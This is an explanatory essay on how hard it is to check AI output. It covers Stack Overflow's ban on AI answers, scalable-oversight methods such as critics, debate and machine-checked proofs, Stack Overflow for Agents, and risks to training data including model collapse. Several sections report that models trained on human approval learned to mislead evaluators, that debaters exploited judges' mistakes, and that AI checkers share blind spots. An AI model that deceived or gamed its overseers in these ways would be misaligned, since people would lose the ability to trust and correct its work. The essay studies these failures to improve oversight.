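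The gap between the effort of producing a submission and the effort of checking it doesn't explain why Stack Overflow chose a ban when others with the same complaint didn't. Part of the reason may be that curl would lose far more by refusing good work than a site whose askers can consult a chatbot themselves. Values matter too. SocArXiv's policy lists reducing the spread of AI text as a goal separate from reducing moderators' work, and LessWrong's argument about testimony would still apply if checking took no effort.

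Stack Overflow has kept its ban on AI answers even though its volunteers are no longer swamped as they were in 2022. This only partly tests whether the burden of checking explains the ban. Each answer still takes more effort to check than to generate, which could justify the ban, but a community that simply wants answers from people could make the same decision.

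## What the cost gap implies for human oversight of AI

Companies that write software with AI and the laboratories that train the models also have more AI output than experts can check. Their problem is much larger than Stack Overflow's, and most of them can't solve it with a ban. Many researchers hope to solve it with scalable oversight, methods meant to let people supervise AI work they can't fully check unaided.

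### The argument from the bans

The bans on AI answers suggest that people will need such methods. Plausibility is a poor guide to correctness, so somebody has to check the work itself. But AI output is growing faster than the limited time experts have to check it, so people can't check all of it.

Expert time is limited, and there is good evidence that plausible answers mislead even people who know the field. In 2023, a group of programmers missed about four in ten of ChatGPT's wrong answers.

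The argument depends mostly on the claim about growth. Suppose, using invented rates, that a company's experts can check all of its AI output today, the output doubles every year, and the experts' hours grow by 10% a year. After five years they can check 5% of the output. To keep checking all of it, they would have to cut the time each check takes by 45% every year.

This argument does not by itself show that oversight will fail. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and most people still pay roughly what they owe. The argument also needs two premises: that the unchecked work contains errors serious enough to matter, and that no easier kind of check would find them.

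*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of ways to make AI agents reliable, points out that supervision also fails when an agent works outside the reviewer's expertise. A company can hire more reviewers to keep up with a fast agent, but extra reviewers won't help if none of them understands the work.

### What a laboratory can do that a moderator can't

A question-and-answer site that lacks the capacity to check an answer can delete it and lose little. A company that depends on AI code would have to replace whatever it deleted, so its realistic choices are to check the code or use it unchecked. Stack Overflow's moderators rejected both of those options. Knowing that AI wrote the code doesn't help the company either, because everyone there already knows.

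An AI agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a wrong answer on a website. A moderator who deletes a wrong answer prevents most of the harm it would have done to later readers. If an agent wipes a customer database, a reviewer who notices the next day can't prevent the loss, so somebody has to check risky actions before the agent takes them.

In other ways, a laboratory is much better placed than a moderator, who has only the finished post and perhaps the author's other posts. The laboratory can ask its model the same question a hundred times, test it on problems with known answers and examine its internal activity. It can also retrain the model, which can remove a whole type of error from every later answer, whereas deleting a post removes only one error.

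Sampling is also more useful to an AI laboratory than to a moderator. If experts check 300 randomly chosen answers from one model and find no errors, its error rate on such questions is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none. This result applies to the model's next million answers of the same kind, while the next post a moderator checks may come from a different model or a less careful person.

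But a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers, and if that error is disastrous, the average is a poor measure of the risk. The result can also go out of date. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, a mathematician's account of working with language models, Idrissi (2026) warns that a system may perform differently after an update, on another subject or on problems chosen in a new way. He wants independent audits to continue even for systems with a good record.

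### Why training on approval can make errors more convincing

Most people who pasted ChatGPT's answers into Stack Overflow weren't trying to exploit its voters' weaknesses. But training can produce answers that exploit such weaknesses in the people who rate them, even if no one intends it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

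Suppose the raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half of the model's answers are correct. They will approve 65% of its answers overall. If training raises the share of correct answers to 60%, approval rises to 70%. But approval also rises to 70% if half of the answers are still correct but the wrong ones become convincing enough that raters approve 50% of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that this happens in practice. When the researchers trained models with an imperfect measure of correctness, the models became better at persuading evaluators even when the models were wrong. The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect measure, rewarding one model only for correct answers to questions and another only for programs that passed every test.

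With the perfect measure, correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong work rose much less. Their overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, training didn't reward the model for explaining its answers well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming task, they became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

A laboratory can therefore avoid much of the problem when it has a reliable test. Many of the tasks that most need human judgment have no such test, and those are the tasks where laboratories are most tempted to train on human approval. The experiment is also two years old, and researchers have since tried to give evaluators better help.

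### AI critics and debates

An AI critic can find errors that an expert would otherwise have to find alone. For example, if a critic flags that `list(set(items))` loses the original order, even a beginner can confirm it in seconds.

Studies from 2022 and 2024 found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the AI critics also invented flaws, according to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Dismissing these false alarms takes time, but the critiques may still be worth using.

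Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A critic finds 18 of these errors but also wrongly objects to 10% of the correct answers (98 of 980), so about five in six of its objections are mistaken. If an expert needs five minutes to settle each objection, finding the 18 errors takes under ten hours, compared with 417 hours for a 25-minute check of every answer. Even at 25 minutes per objection, the work would take about 48 hours. The saving depends on the critic finding most of the errors, because nobody will check the answers it doesn't flag.

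Better models don't by themselves make oversight dependable. Research from 2022 found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. A 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games found that debate did best for a given difference in strength between the supervisor and the system, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system got stronger.

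In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. If one model defends a false answer, its opponent can point out the flaw, so the judge may only need to follow the exchange. In early results summarized in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

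The researchers ran their own experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general subject. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debate, each copy wrote three statements of up to 100 words.

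People who judged alone were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements. They were right 51.3% of the time before the questioning and 48.8% after it.

The debates therefore changed people's minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, but the judges were still wrong in about four cases out of ten. If the group had about 92 people, as the percentages suggest, their true accuracy after the debate could be anywhere from 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment gives good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but much weaker evidence that it makes non-experts reliable judges.

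Weaker AI models gained less as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. A laboratory that wants to save human time by having a weaker model judge the debates can't assume that the results from human judges will hold for that model.

Other work changes the rules of debate or uses debate in training. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AI advisers check together which claims are valid instead of trying to win. The paper reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. Carro and colleagues also mention two training experiments from 2026. In one, debate reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). In the other, accuracy on mathematical problems rose when a weaker model judged the debates, but the debaters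 also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Another approach is to supervise each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that this works best in mathematics, where a single step often has a checkable answer. An agent negotiating with a supplier takes many steps that nobody can mark right or wrong at the time. According to the survey, it is too early to rank these methods for agents in everyday use.

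### Can models judge answers that nobody has confirmed?

Most tests of AI judges use questions with known answers, but oversight matters most when nobody knows the answer yet. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from unanswered Stack Exchange questions. They started with about three million from 80 of the network's sites and kept those that were at least two years old and had attracted views and upvotes. AI models and then people narrowed the set to 500, mostly in science and technology.

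The researchers couldn't measure how well an AI judge performed on questions without known answers, so they first tested the judges on 500 answers to very hard exam questions whose correct answers were known. The published percentages imply that about 65 of the 500 were correct.

When asked only whether each answer was correct, Claude Sonnet 3.7 approved about 445 of the 500. Only 13% of those were right, the same share as in the whole set, so its approval gave no indication that an answer was correct. In the strictest procedure, two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each answer several times in different ways, and an answer passed only if both approved it. Of the 40 answers that passed, 16 were correct.

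That procedure gave the right verdict on 85% of the answers, but rejecting every answer would have been right for 87%. The share of approved answers that are correct is more useful to an expert than overall accuracy. If each check takes 15 minutes, an expert who reads all 500 answers needs nearly two hours for each correct one. Reading only the 40 approved answers cuts that to under 40 minutes, but the expert misses the other 49 correct answers.

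The results on the unanswered questions were worse. For 144 of the 500, at least one AI answer passed the automatic checks. People were able to check 91 of these questions and found that the AI had answered ten, or 11%, correctly. On the exam questions, 31–40% of approved answers had been correct, depending on the version of the procedure. Many of the wrong answers cited references that didn't exist, and the AI judges hadn't noticed.

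The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would almost certainly answer more of the questions. Ten answers to questions that had gone unanswered for years were worth having. But the automatic checks only reduced the number of answers to review, and experts still had to decide which were right. They had not finished reviewing 144 questions when the results were published.

### When several checkers make the same mistake

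Having more models check an answer catches more errors only if they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they always miss the same ones, it stays at 20%.

In practice, the wrong answers that different checkers miss probably overlap only partly. In the table's third column, every checker misses the same 10% of wrong answers, and each misses enough others to bring its total to 20%.

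| Checkers | Wrong answers all miss, if independent | If half of each checker's misses are shared | If all fail alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% | 20% |

When checkers share blind spots, the second checker helps quite a lot, the third barely helps, and no number of checkers gets below 10%. Models trained on much the same text, or by the same company, are likely to share many blind spots.

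The experiments fit this pattern. Nie and colleagues found that when five models voted on whether an answer was correct, 18% of the answers approved by a majority were right, compared with 22% of those approved when o3 judged alone. Models also overrated answers from other models by the same developer. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges. Weighting votes by confidence, or in a similar way, raised people's accuracy the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges' votes significantly improved their accuracy.

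Discussion among similar AI judges could even do harm. On such panels, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than mistaken minorities corrected theirs, even when the correct minority had been more confident. On panels of different models, mistaken minorities were the ones that switched more often.

Idrissi uses several models sensibly. He asks two or three others what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically himself. He uses their objections, which he can check, but doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation.

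A company can measure how often its checkers miss the same errors by planting known ones. If two checkers each miss 20% of the planted errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 4%. If both miss the same 15% instead, a third checker of the same kind will add little, and a different kind of check would probably add more. A program that runs code and a person who reads it tend to miss different errors, while two language models reading the same code may both be misled by the same comment.

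### What a machine-checkable proof leaves for people

Mathematics in 2026 is the best example so far of checking AI work that few people could have produced. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) writes that AI has solved major problems and is already better at some of them than most mathematicians. Goldberg, an Oxford computer scientist who works on such problems herself, didn't believe this until she saw it in late July 2026. She sees a turning point in the 8 September announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

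Readers can check some of these results without special tools. The Jacobian conjecture said that if a function is built from polynomials and a certain determinant of its derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial function can undo it. AI found a counterexample that was extremely hard to find but is only a few lines long. A reader can check it with routine algebra, by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means that nothing can undo the function.

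A long proof written in ordinary prose has no such shortcut. Idrissi finds that a model can surround one mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics. The mistake may be an extra assumption or a theorem used where it doesn't apply, and finding it takes expertise.

A machine-checkable proof removes most of that work. The author, who may be an AI model, writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A false step fails this check however persuasive it sounds, because the kernel applies only the rules of logic.

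This is close to David Hilbert's definition of proof from about a century ago, which Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* Under that definition, every line is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines, "A" and "A implies B". Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article written strictly that way. Papers leave out steps that experts can fill in, and a reader has to judge whether the gaps are harmless.

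People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they wanted. Suppose somebody wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version defines a prime as a number with no divisor strictly between 1 and itself. That definition makes 1 a prime, so the claim becomes easier, since 8 can be 7 + 1 as well as 5 + 3. Lean could correctly accept a proof of this version, and the real conjecture would remain open.

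A reader also has to check the axioms. If the author added one that assumes the hard part of the theorem, the rest may follow correctly even though the hard part was never proved. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so this check is short. The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Goldberg links to an August 2026 report on a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through. Running the proof through a second checker written by different programmers reduces this risk, because the two are less likely to have the same bug.

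How much experts must read now depends mainly on the length of the theorem and its definitions. Suppose a formal proof has two million lines, and the theorem and its definitions take up 200. At ten seconds a line, reading the whole proof would take more than 5,500 hours. Reading the 200 lines carefully, at five minutes each, would take about 17 hours.

But nobody who reads only those 200 lines will know why the theorem is true. Goldberg compares a formal proof to walking directions that describe where to put each foot. Someone who follows them exactly will arrive but won't learn the route. Idrissi thinks the work isn't finished until somebody understands the result, but that just knowing a statement is true can also be very valuable. Both point out that results are now arriving faster than people can make sense of them.

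Understanding may matter less for oversight than it does to mathematicians. Engineers who need a guarantee that a program never reads outside its memory can use a verified proof even if it gives them no insight. But people who want to know whether the same method will work on the next problem, or what a result means for other work, need more than a certificate of correctness.

Most AI work is harder to check than mathematics because nobody can state exactly what a correct result would be. Software falls between the two. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) argues that vague instructions to a coding agent seem to save effort but leave a person to decide, after every attempt, whether the result is what they wanted. Tests written in advance take effort but apply the same standard every time. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, likewise says that reading every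 line was never the most effective way to validate a change. Someone still has to decide what the tests should require, and a missing test can let a wrong result pass, just as a badly stated theorem can.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

In June 2026, Stack Overflow opened a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate site on which AI agents do much of the checking. Its main site still banned AI answers. In the launch post, Stack Overflow (2026) gives the same reason for the new site that moderators gave for the ban: plausible answers have become easy to produce, but finding out which ones work is still hard.

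An agent that gets stuck on a programming task first searches the site for a solution. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. Under the site's instructions, it should show the draft to its human owner before publishing. Other agents and developers who later try the solution report whether it worked, what they had to change and under what conditions. Agents can post open questions, notes on bugs they have fixed, or reusable designs called blueprints.

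Every agent belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account, and its record affects that person's reputation. People earn points on the main site mostly by writing, but the company says they earn them here by verifying what others wrote. This gives owners a reason to have their agents check other agents' work.

The design could make checking much less work. An agent that needs a fix will run it anyway, so reporting the result takes almost no extra effort. Twenty reports from different projects would also cover more versions and settings than one expert could try.

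However, a fix can work for the agent that tried it and still be wrong. An agent that uses `list(set(items))` on a task where the order doesn't matter will truthfully report success, and so will the next ten agents with similar tasks. A security flaw may not show up in any of their reports. If the agents run on the same few models, their reports are also less independent than they look, especially when they judge a solution by reading it. Rewarding verification also encourages careless verification, just as rewarding answers encouraged careless answers. An owner could have an agent approve dozens of posts without running any code, and someone would then have to check those approvals.

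The permanent link to a human account makes abuse riskier. In Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, the company's vice-president of product, Alex Lato, said that every agent has a name tag with a real person's name on it. The owner's review of drafts may be a weaker safeguard, since an owner with a dozen busy agents, about as many as Lato had, has little time for each post.

Contributors to the main site received the project badly at first. Its announcement on the company's meta forum had a score of −48 in June (goncalovelosa, 2026, *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*). The company continued the project and on 29 October included it in a blog post arguing that reports of its death were exaggerated. The post, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), describes the service as an exchange where agents share knowledge and verify solutions.

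The public information about its results concerns use. Lato called the test version "quite successful" but gave no accuracy figures. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people were eventually registering agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin, but gives no source for the figure. The show notes for PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* report that by December, agents were using the debugging notes and blueprints more than the questions and answers. None of these accounts gives the share of verified solutions that are correct, or compares it with the share for solutions no other agent has tried.

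## What the cost gap implies for training data

When people vote on an answer, accept it or correct it in a comment, they leave a record of what they thought of it. AI developers train models on these records. If AI answers make the records less reliable, or fewer people stay to create them, later models may have less to learn from.

### What developers get from a question-and-answer site

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Most of that text comes from ordinary web pages, which seldom state a problem and then solve it. A typical Stack Exchange page does, and a chatbot must likewise solve the problems its users state.

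*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes how one open training set uses the network's public data. The set's compilers always put the accepted answer first and include the comments, though a developer can leave the comments out. Each page therefore contains the question, then the answer that worked for the asker, then alternatives and objections. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining text includes a Stack Exchange set covering 364 communities. The network has 173 sites, so the count probably includes their meta sites.

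Votes become useful at a later stage, when developers train a chatbot on human preferences. They usually train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. The scores of two answers, A and B, predict which one people will prefer:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, it predicts an 88% chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the preferences people expressed.

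Developers have to pay people to compare answers, but forum users have already compared millions for free. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) first trained reward models on 5.8 million pairs of these ranked answers, so the models needed fewer paid comparisons afterwards.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested which forum's votes make the best training data. They took 800,000 pairs of answers from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and labeled the answer with more net votes as the better one. Then they trained a separate copy of the same model on each set. On RewardBench, a test of whether a model can pick the better of two answers, the Stack Exchange version scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. It also scored highest on the other four tests. A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did almost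 as well, even on questions unrelated to mathematics.

Wang and colleagues then trained larger models on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the point of the question, but not at predicting matters of taste. So the votes seem to contain information about correctness, although the comparison can't separate the effect of Stack Exchange's voting rules from that of its technical subjects.

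Upvotes depend partly on how common a problem is, so developers compare answers to the same question. The Stack Overflow answers in the training data for *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) averaged 9.5 upvotes, with a standard deviation of 61.6, because a few answers to very common problems had huge scores. But in the paper's experiment, a reward model trained only on upvotes scored AI answers with relevant evidence below irrelevant answers taken from related questions. The model probably never learned to penalize irrelevance, because every answer in its training pairs was an attempt at the question asked.

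Such comparisons need questions with at least two answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) used a set of more than 10 million question-answer pairs, drawn only from questions with more than two answers. In the five months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow received about three answers for every four questions, so at least 63% of new questions had fewer than two answers.

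### Licensing the archive, and the protest of 2024

Contributors publish their posts under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse them if they give credit and release adapted versions under the same license. In June 2023, the company stopped giving away regular copies of the data. Wu and colleagues found that contributors saw this as a breach of the network's commitment to free knowledge, and that some began archiving the data themselves. The company later resumed providing copies.

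Since the posts are free to reuse, an AI company that pays for them is probably buying convenient access to current data and an agreement on how to give credit. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told MLOps Community that OpenAI, Google, the cloud providers and "all the AI labs" officially license the data.

Only the OpenAI agreement caused a revolt. Stack Overflow (2024) announced on 6 May that OpenAI would use its data service to improve its models and would show credited Stack Overflow content inside ChatGPT. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models to develop its own AI products. The announcement described the archive of more than 59 million questions and answers as "vetted" and "accurate". Volunteers had done the vetting, and the ban on posting ChatGPT's answers was still in force.

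Some contributors responded by trying to delete or overwrite their answers. One user quoted by ITPro described changing their highest-rated answers to a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the answers and suspended the account for seven days. According to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, the company defended the suspensions by citing its terms, under which contributions are "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow".

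Chandrasekar put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. That makes the protest look smaller than it was, because most users have never written an answer. Only about 20,000 people mainly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT's release. If 300 protesters all belonged to that group, they would have made up 1.5% of it.

Deleting answers couldn't have kept them out of AI training, since complete copies of the archive were already circulating. It would mainly have hurt other programmers who needed those answers. Protesters had more power over their future answers, because the company couldn't restore answers they hadn't written.

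The company's finances depend less on new posts than they used to. Sherwood News reports that its annual revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release, to $115 million, and that its yearly loss has fallen from $84 million to $22 million, partly through mass layoffs. Most of the money comes from products for businesses, including one with an AI add-on that draws on the public archive, and some comes from data licensing. Prosus, which owns the company, wrote off $372 million of the company's value in March 2024 but called the company's data and community "unique and essential to train new models", according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*.

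AI companies are willing to pay for the data, which suggests that it is still valuable to them. This doesn't show how valuable new answers are for training, because the same agreements cover the old archive and the display of answers in chatbots.

### How unchecked AI answers would damage the labels

A wrong AI answer harms a training set most when it looks as good as a correct one. Suppose a developer picks a question with one correct and one wrong answer, each judged by one voter. The developer treats the higher-scoring answer as better and skips the question if the scores are equal.

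If voters test answers, and upvote 90% of correct ones and 10% of wrong ones, there is an 81% chance that only the correct answer has an upvote and a 1% chance that only the wrong one does. When the scores differ, the label is right 99% of the time. If voters go by appearance, and upvote 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the two chances are 30% and 20%, so the label is right only 60% of the time.

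A reward model can still learn something from millions of pairs labeled like this, because random mistakes partly cancel out, but more data won't remove a bias that voters share. If voters consistently prefer confident, tidy prose, a chatbot trained on their votes will produce more of it, and anyone who posts its answers will give voters even more convincing errors to judge.

The amount of AI text in the data varies from site to site. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) covers 3.8 million answers on 170 of the network's sites, excluding Stack Overflow, and tracks 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure". From the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted. To rule out ordinary drift in vocabulary, Liu drew 1,000 lists of other words that had been equally common. The largest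 rise for any list was about 7%.

The AI words rose about 29% relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where answers were edited least before ChatGPT, but didn't rise on the most edited third. This difference followed how often authors edited their own answers, and edits by other people added little. The same pattern appears among answers that nobody ever edited, so the removal of AI text through editing doesn't seem to explain it. Perhaps people on sites with a habit of revision used AI less, but Liu couldn't test this because he couldn't observe who used AI.

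A developer could use these results to decide which sites to treat with caution, but not which individual answers to remove. Even in 2021 and 2022, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the 56 words. If that share rose by 14%, to 6.4%, about seven in eight of the answers containing such a word would be expected without any AI use. *Context Collapse* (2026) mentions two other methods. AI companies can watermark their models' text with hidden statistical patterns, or developers can run detectors and give suspected AI text less weight in training. Detectors have the same problems that moderators encountered in 2023, though wrongly discarding a human answer does far less harm than wrongly suspending its author.

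The simplest way to filter posts is by date. No post from before 30 November 2022 contains text from ChatGPT, so a developer who keeps only those posts can be almost certain that people wrote them. But the training set will then contain no answers about software released since.

### Model collapse in a simple case

Even without votes, AI text in the training data could do damage through model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. This can happen even if every model learns as well as its data allow.

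Suppose a set of numbers follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The first model draws 100 of them and estimates their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The next model estimates a new mean and variance from 100 numbers drawn from the first model's bell curve instead of the original set, and each later model does the same with the curve of the model before it.

A sample's values are always a little closer to their own average than to the true mean. In a sample of n numbers, the average squared distance from the sample's own average is therefore expected to be 1 − 1/n times the true variance. With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the expected variance, and after 100 generations about 37% (0.99^100) is left. The later bell curves are narrower, so they rarely produce the unusual values that the original contained.

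Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. A typical chain of models still loses about 1% of its variance per generation, while a few chains with unusually large variances keep the average constant. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with the corrected estimate, the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1.

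Model collapse can take a very long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With samples of a million numbers instead of 100, a hundred generations would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance.

Rare items disappear much sooner than common ones. Suresh and colleagues also studied models that learn only how often each word occurs. By their formula, a word that appears once in the original data has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while one that appears 20 times has about a 97% chance. If the same holds for answers, the standard way to sort a list would probably survive, but a fix that one person posted in 2013 for an obscure printer driver could easily be lost.

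### When the original data are kept

Shumailov and colleagues also tested real language models. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. They then used the resulting model to generate an artificial data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 20 to 28 points. It had been 34 for the model trained on the real articles. Later models also produced some text that the first would never have produced.

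In another version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance declined only slightly. These models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result suggested that even a modest amount of human text helps a lot.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data with each new model. The web keeps its old pages as it gains new ones. The researchers trained small language models on short children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, later models got steadily worse. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, later models stayed as good or improved. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written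 the original stories, so the experiment tests whether keeping the first data set helps, not whether human writing has a special benefit.

They also explained the difference mathematically for simple linear models, in which each generation adds some error to what it inherited. If new data replace old data, every generation adds the same amount. If the data accumulate, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first, because its output is a small part of a growing set. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65. In a third arrangement, each generation trains only on AI data but uses more of it than the last, and generation i adds 1/i as much error as the first. The table gives the total error, with the first model's error as 1.

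| Generations | New data replace old | Only AI data, but more each time | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.63 |

Keeping old data addresses the most alarming version of the worry, but it didn't prevent all damage in practice. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate pictures of faces, quality still declined slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. A developer also may not have enough computing power to train on everything. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and Dey studied models that each train on a fixed amount of data drawn from a growing pool of real and AI data. The models' performance got worse gradually, without the rapid collapse seen in the earlier experiments.

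Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counted eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argued that the popular warnings rest on unrealistic experiments. Collapse may be unlikely if it means that models become useless, but already a danger if it means that rare knowledge gets lost.

Collapse is also avoidable in more recent theory. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on one another's output. A model can train entirely on AI data without collapsing if all its sources trace back to stable data, but it collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from a model that has no such source. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses keeping a high enough share of real data.

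Stack Overflow's archive is the kind of stable source that these results support using, and new AI answers can't alter the copies developers already hold. But the experiments measure how well models retain information about a world that doesn't change. Even a complete record of what programmers knew about Python in 2022 would contain nothing about a library released in 2026.

### Filtering AI answers before training on them

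Developers can also check AI answers and train only on those that pass. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that a verifier passes, and b the share of wrong answers that it passes. The share of correct answers among those that pass is then:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If half of the answers are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, of the answers that pass are correct. Like an upvote, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct, here by a/b = 0.9/0.3 = 3.

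| Correct before | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Kept out of 1,000 | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 600 | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 840 | 96% |
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 360 | 25% |
| 50% | 30% | 1% | 155 | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 39 | 77% |

The stricter verifier in the last two rows rejects 70% of the correct answers. A laboratory can accept that loss because its model will generate another thousand answers in minutes. A question-and-answer site couldn't treat its contributors that way, and the ease of generating answers makes its checking harder.

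The formula also shows why hard questions remain a problem. In the earlier test of AI judges on very hard exam questions, even the strictest procedure raised the share of correct answers from 13% to only 40%, so training data made from the answers it passed would still be mostly wrong.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued that selecting good samples is enough to prevent collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of AI data was much better for training than unverified AI data, and in some settings better than the full set of human data. The last result is plausible because human data contain errors too, and nobody had filtered them in the same way.

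Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated rounds of this process in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated badly without a filter. When a verifier filtered the output, they became about as clear as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images, because the verifier supplied information that the first model lacked.

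But a model can't keep improving this way unless its verifier is perfectly reliable. For linear models, Yi and colleagues proved that repeated retraining brings the model's estimate to the verifier's best estimate. A stricter filter changes only how fast it gets there. If the verifier's estimate is wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse. Experiments with digits and with a small language model that summarized news articles fitted the theory.

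Suppose the verifier for programming answers is an older AI model that was trained only on version 2 of a library. It will pass outdated answers and reject correct ones about version 3 because they contradict its training data. Each round of training will then make the new model more confident about version 2. A verifier that installs version 3 and runs the code avoids this problem because its verdict depends on the current software.

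The effort of checking limits which kinds of AI-generated data developers can trust. If experts took 25 minutes per answer, as researchers did when they labeled ChatGPT's errors, checking a million answers would take about 417,000 hours, or more than 200 people working full time for a year. Automatic tests that took a minute each would need about 17,000 hours of computer time. So verified data will be plentiful for questions a program can settle but scarce for those that need judgment, such as whether a database design will still work when a company has ten times as many customers.

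### Will models run short of human answers?

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned in 2023 that people who ask ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow reduce the supply of text from which future models could learn. Since then, the number of new questions has fallen by about 99%. Cornelißen points out that this matters most for new frameworks and versions, which now attract hardly any public questions. When a programmer solves a problem with an AI tool, the solution usually stays in a private chat.

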